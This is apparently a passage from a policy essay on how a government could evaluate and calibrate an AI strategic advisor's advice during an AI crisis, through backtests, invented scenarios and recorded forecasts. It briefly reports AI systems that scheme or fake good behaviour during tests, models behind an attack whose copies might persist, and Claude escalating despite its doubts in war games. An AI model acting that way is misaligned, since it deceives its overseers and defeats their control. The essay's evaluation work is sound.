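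A good result would therefore support a method of building advisors more than any particular advisor. Testers could tune the 1946 version of Ranke-4B on earlier crises, describe the situation in Berlin in 1948 and ask for advice. Its training data probably covers Hiroshima but no standoff between two nuclear powers, much as the training data of today's models covers the July attack on Hugging Face but no war over AI. If tuning improved the advice on Berlin, the same kind of tuning might help a modern advisor in an AI crisis, though what helps a small model may not help a large one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on texts from before 1918, cites earlier research showing that language models get worse on text from after their training and that making them larger doesn't fix this.

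### Invented AI crises

Instead of using past crises, testers could write scenarios like the crisis the prime minister faces. Specialists in AI, diplomacy and military planning would each draft scenarios that the developer never sees. The advisor and several teams of former officials would then advise on the same scenarios, and judges would grade the advice without knowing who wrote it.

The testers would also need a version of each scenario without AI. In the prime minister's case, the rival could threaten a nuclear reactor instead of a data centre. If the advisor is right in 75% of the reactor versions and 60% of the data centre versions, its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower when the crisis involves AI. The former officials would take the same tests, so the testers could compare their drop in accuracy with the advisor's. RAND's games lacked this comparison.

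No outcome exists to show who was right. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* observes that high-level strategy gets little or no feedback from reality and depends on human evaluation. People can evaluate some parts of the advice better than others. Engineers can judge whether a developer could verify that every copy of a model has stopped, and experienced negotiators can judge whether an offer is clear, but nobody is an expert on whether a government would go to war over an unfinished AI model.

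No one appears to have measured how far experts agree about advice in invented AI crises. There are reasons to expect a lot of disagreement. Superforecasters and AI specialists differed widely in their forecasts of AI progress. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, writes that experts now disagree strongly about important aspects of the AI transition and about what to do.

Disagreement among judges makes a good advisor look worse. Suppose two judges grade each piece of advice as sound or unsound and agree 70% of the time. If they are equally reliable and make mistakes independently, each is right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. One such judge would score an advisor who is right 80% of the time at about 69%, and a leader who is right 60% of the time at about 56%. The advisor's 20-point lead would shrink to about 13 points. A majority vote of five such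 judges would bring it back up to about 18 points.

Adding judges doesn't help if they all share the same mistake. In 1948 a panel of physicists and generals might have agreed with Blackett that atomic bombs could not decide a war, and within a decade they would have been wrong. A high score in an invented crisis shows that the advisor reasons about new facts in a way today's experts approve of, but it is weaker evidence that the advice would work.

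Before the exercise starts, testers could write down some facts about the scenario, such as whether the rival is bluffing. This would give them right answers to score against, but the advisor would then earn points for sharing the scenario writer's assumptions. The results will also depend on details such as whether the scenario gives the advisor a goal. Developing several versions of each crisis would raise the cost, which is already high because former officials and good judges are scarce.

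### Recording advice before the outcome

In live use, the staff would store each forecast and recommendation with a time stamp, along with what the government did, and score them later. The developer must not be able to edit these records, and the staff would have to keep all of them, or the developer could cite only the successes.

The test can still go wrong if the questions are not really open. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asked five models questions that closed in September 2026 or later, at least 19 months after the latest knowledge cutoff stated by the models' developers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoffs are unreliable and that only a model's release date is a safe limit.

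Serious crises are too rare for this test, but small AI incidents now happen often, and questions about them can be answered quickly. When OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, an advisor could have estimated the chance that another copy would turn up within two weeks, and the answer came in six days. An advisor could also predict whose agents carried out an intrusion and how many more victims will come forward. The organisations OpenAI has notified could supply hundreds of such questions, but these would all concern one company's systems, so they would provide less evidence than their number suggests.

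Recorded advice is harder to score because the government acts on it. Suppose an advisor gives a 70% chance that agents will break into a ministry, the ministry closes the gap, and no break-in follows. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even if 70% was the right estimate before the fix. The advisor should therefore record one forecast for each course the government might take, and the staff should score only the forecast for the course the government took.

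In minor incidents where officials have no strong preference, the government could also choose at random between the advisor's plan and its own staff's. The results would show directly whose plans work better, which no backtest can do. To tell a success rate of 80% from one of 60%, the government would need about 80 incidents under each kind of plan. It could plausibly see that many computer break-ins, but not that many ultimatums, and developers may replace the model before the incidents are over.

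Companies have limited reason to pay for these tests. In a comment on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence*, Goldhaber expects strategic skill to improve along with general ability, but expects validation and auditing to need deliberate work.

### How much weight to give the advice

If the staff have run some of these tests and the results are mixed, the prime minister can still use them to decide what to ask the advisor. If the advisor did badly in crises where a rival was serious, she should ask what evidence it would expect to see if this rival were serious, and have an intelligence officer look for it. If the advisor handled offers well, she can spend less time on the wording of its proposal.

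She can also make the advisor list how the ultimatum differs from its past cases before making a recommendation. The era split can test whether these warnings are useful. They are if the advisor is right in 80% of the post-1945 crises it called familiar and 50% of those it called new, but not if it is right in 62% of both. Claude wrote down its doubts in Payne's nuclear games and then escalated anyway, so the staff should also check whether a warning changes the recommendation.

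Greenblatt discusses a larger version of her problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He expects that as AI systems become more capable, people will find it increasingly impractical not to hand decisions over to them. He focuses on the point at which AI systems do virtually all the work of managing the risks from AI, including the strategy. He would hand this work over to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue their own goals.

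He also allows for handing over one task at a time. If AI systems were reliable on everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices themselves until later systems were ready to make them. The prime minister could similarly let the advisor check calculations and draft messages, but decide for herself whether to stop training the model.

Greenblatt wants developers to build tests of behaviour, improve the systems until they pass, and avoid overfitting. He accepts that the tests must be informative about work that nobody can check. His plan assumes that ordinary changes over time are unlikely, on their own, to make good tests highly misleading. A sceptic about transfer would dispute this. OFHEO's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac misled the government after ordinary changes in the mortgage market. But that test used a fixed equation, and a capable AI system may notice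 changes that the equation couldn't account for. An era split would test Greenblatt's assumption. He also sets aside systems that fake good behaviour during tests, but the prime minister can't ignore them when the advisor's maker may own the data centre.

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks when an organisation should give an AI strategist authority. In his model, an organisation's payoff is higher when its choices are right and when they fit together. For example, suppose the foreign ministry writes to a rival while the defence ministry decides whether to mobilise. If each right choice is worth 2 and a good fit is worth 5, two wrong choices that fit are worth 5 in total, while two right choices that clash are worth 4. A strategist can therefore add value by getting everyone to follow one plan, even if it isn't the best plan.

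Gans finds that strategists need formal authority most when others don't already believe them. He presumes that AI is better where data are plentiful and that people are better in new or ambiguous situations. If so, managers would willingly follow an AI on data-rich questions, so its formal authority would matter least where its analysis is best. He recommends giving AI different levels of authority for different kinds of decision, and increasing its authority as it proves effective.

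This fits the prime minister's case in that success on familiar questions shouldn't automatically earn the advisor more authority on unfamiliar ones. But the model can't show that she would do better than the advisor in an AI crisis, because Gans assumes that people have the advantage in new situations. He calls his picture of AI a caricature and the paper a thought experiment.

How much she should rely on uncertain advice also depends on whether she can undo the action it recommends. Suppose the advisor recommends deleting the model to end the standoff, and the staff suggest pausing its training instead. Deleting gains 10 units if the advisor has read the rival correctly and loses 30 if it hasn't. Pausing gains 6 or loses 4. If the advisor is right 80% of the time, deleting gains 2 units on average and pausing gains 4. At 55%, deleting loses 8 on average and pausing gains 1.5. Deleting is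 better only if the advisor is right more than about 87% of the time.

A pause lets her act on the advice without relying entirely on its record. It isn't fully reversible, because she can't recover the lost time and the rival may learn that threats work. She can also separate the claims she can check from those she can't. Her own engineers may be able to verify that the developer has stopped training, but nobody can verify before the deadline that a pause will satisfy the rival.

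Other sources help only if they are independent. If a bluff was as likely as not beforehand, and an advisor that is right 70% of the time says the rival is bluffing, the chance of a bluff is 70%. It rises to about 78% if a minister who is right 60% of the time independently agrees, but stays at 70% if the minister got his opinion from the same model. A government that wants a second opinion in a crisis needs analysts who form their views before seeing the advisor's answer.

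### When checking takes too long

All these precautions take time, and the prime minister has four days. Suppose each day of delay does 0.5 units of harm, a wrong decision does 4, and each day of checking catches half of the advisor's remaining mistakes. If the advisor is right 55% of the time, the first day of checking prevents 0.45 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.9 units of harm on average, which is more than the delay causes. A second day prevents 0.45, which is less. If the advisor is right 80% of the time, even the first day prevents only 0.4, so the prime minister should act at once.

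The more the advisor's accuracy falls in unfamiliar crises, the more time she should spend checking its advice. This gives the staff a practical reason to run an era split before any crisis starts, although she can't tell from two breaks whether 55% or 80% is closer.

Greenblatt thinks that in a great rush, with no way to get more time, handing over fully to AI systems is probably the best strategy available, although he doesn't argue for this in the post and says it would carry huge risks. He would much rather have more time. He guesses that systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. This guess is untested and concerns systems that people have already worked to make trustworthy.

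Governments can do some of the checking in advance. Ministers could agree now which reversible steps, such as disconnecting a compromised network, an official may take on the advisor's word, and which need a second opinion however little time is left. In a crisis that lasts minutes, they could take only the steps they had already agreed on.

Rules like these create their own weakness if rivals learn them. A rival that knows the prime minister pauses whenever her advisor calls a situation new could add an unfamiliar feature to every threat. She could keep the rules secret to reduce the danger, but her allies would then find it harder to predict her actions.
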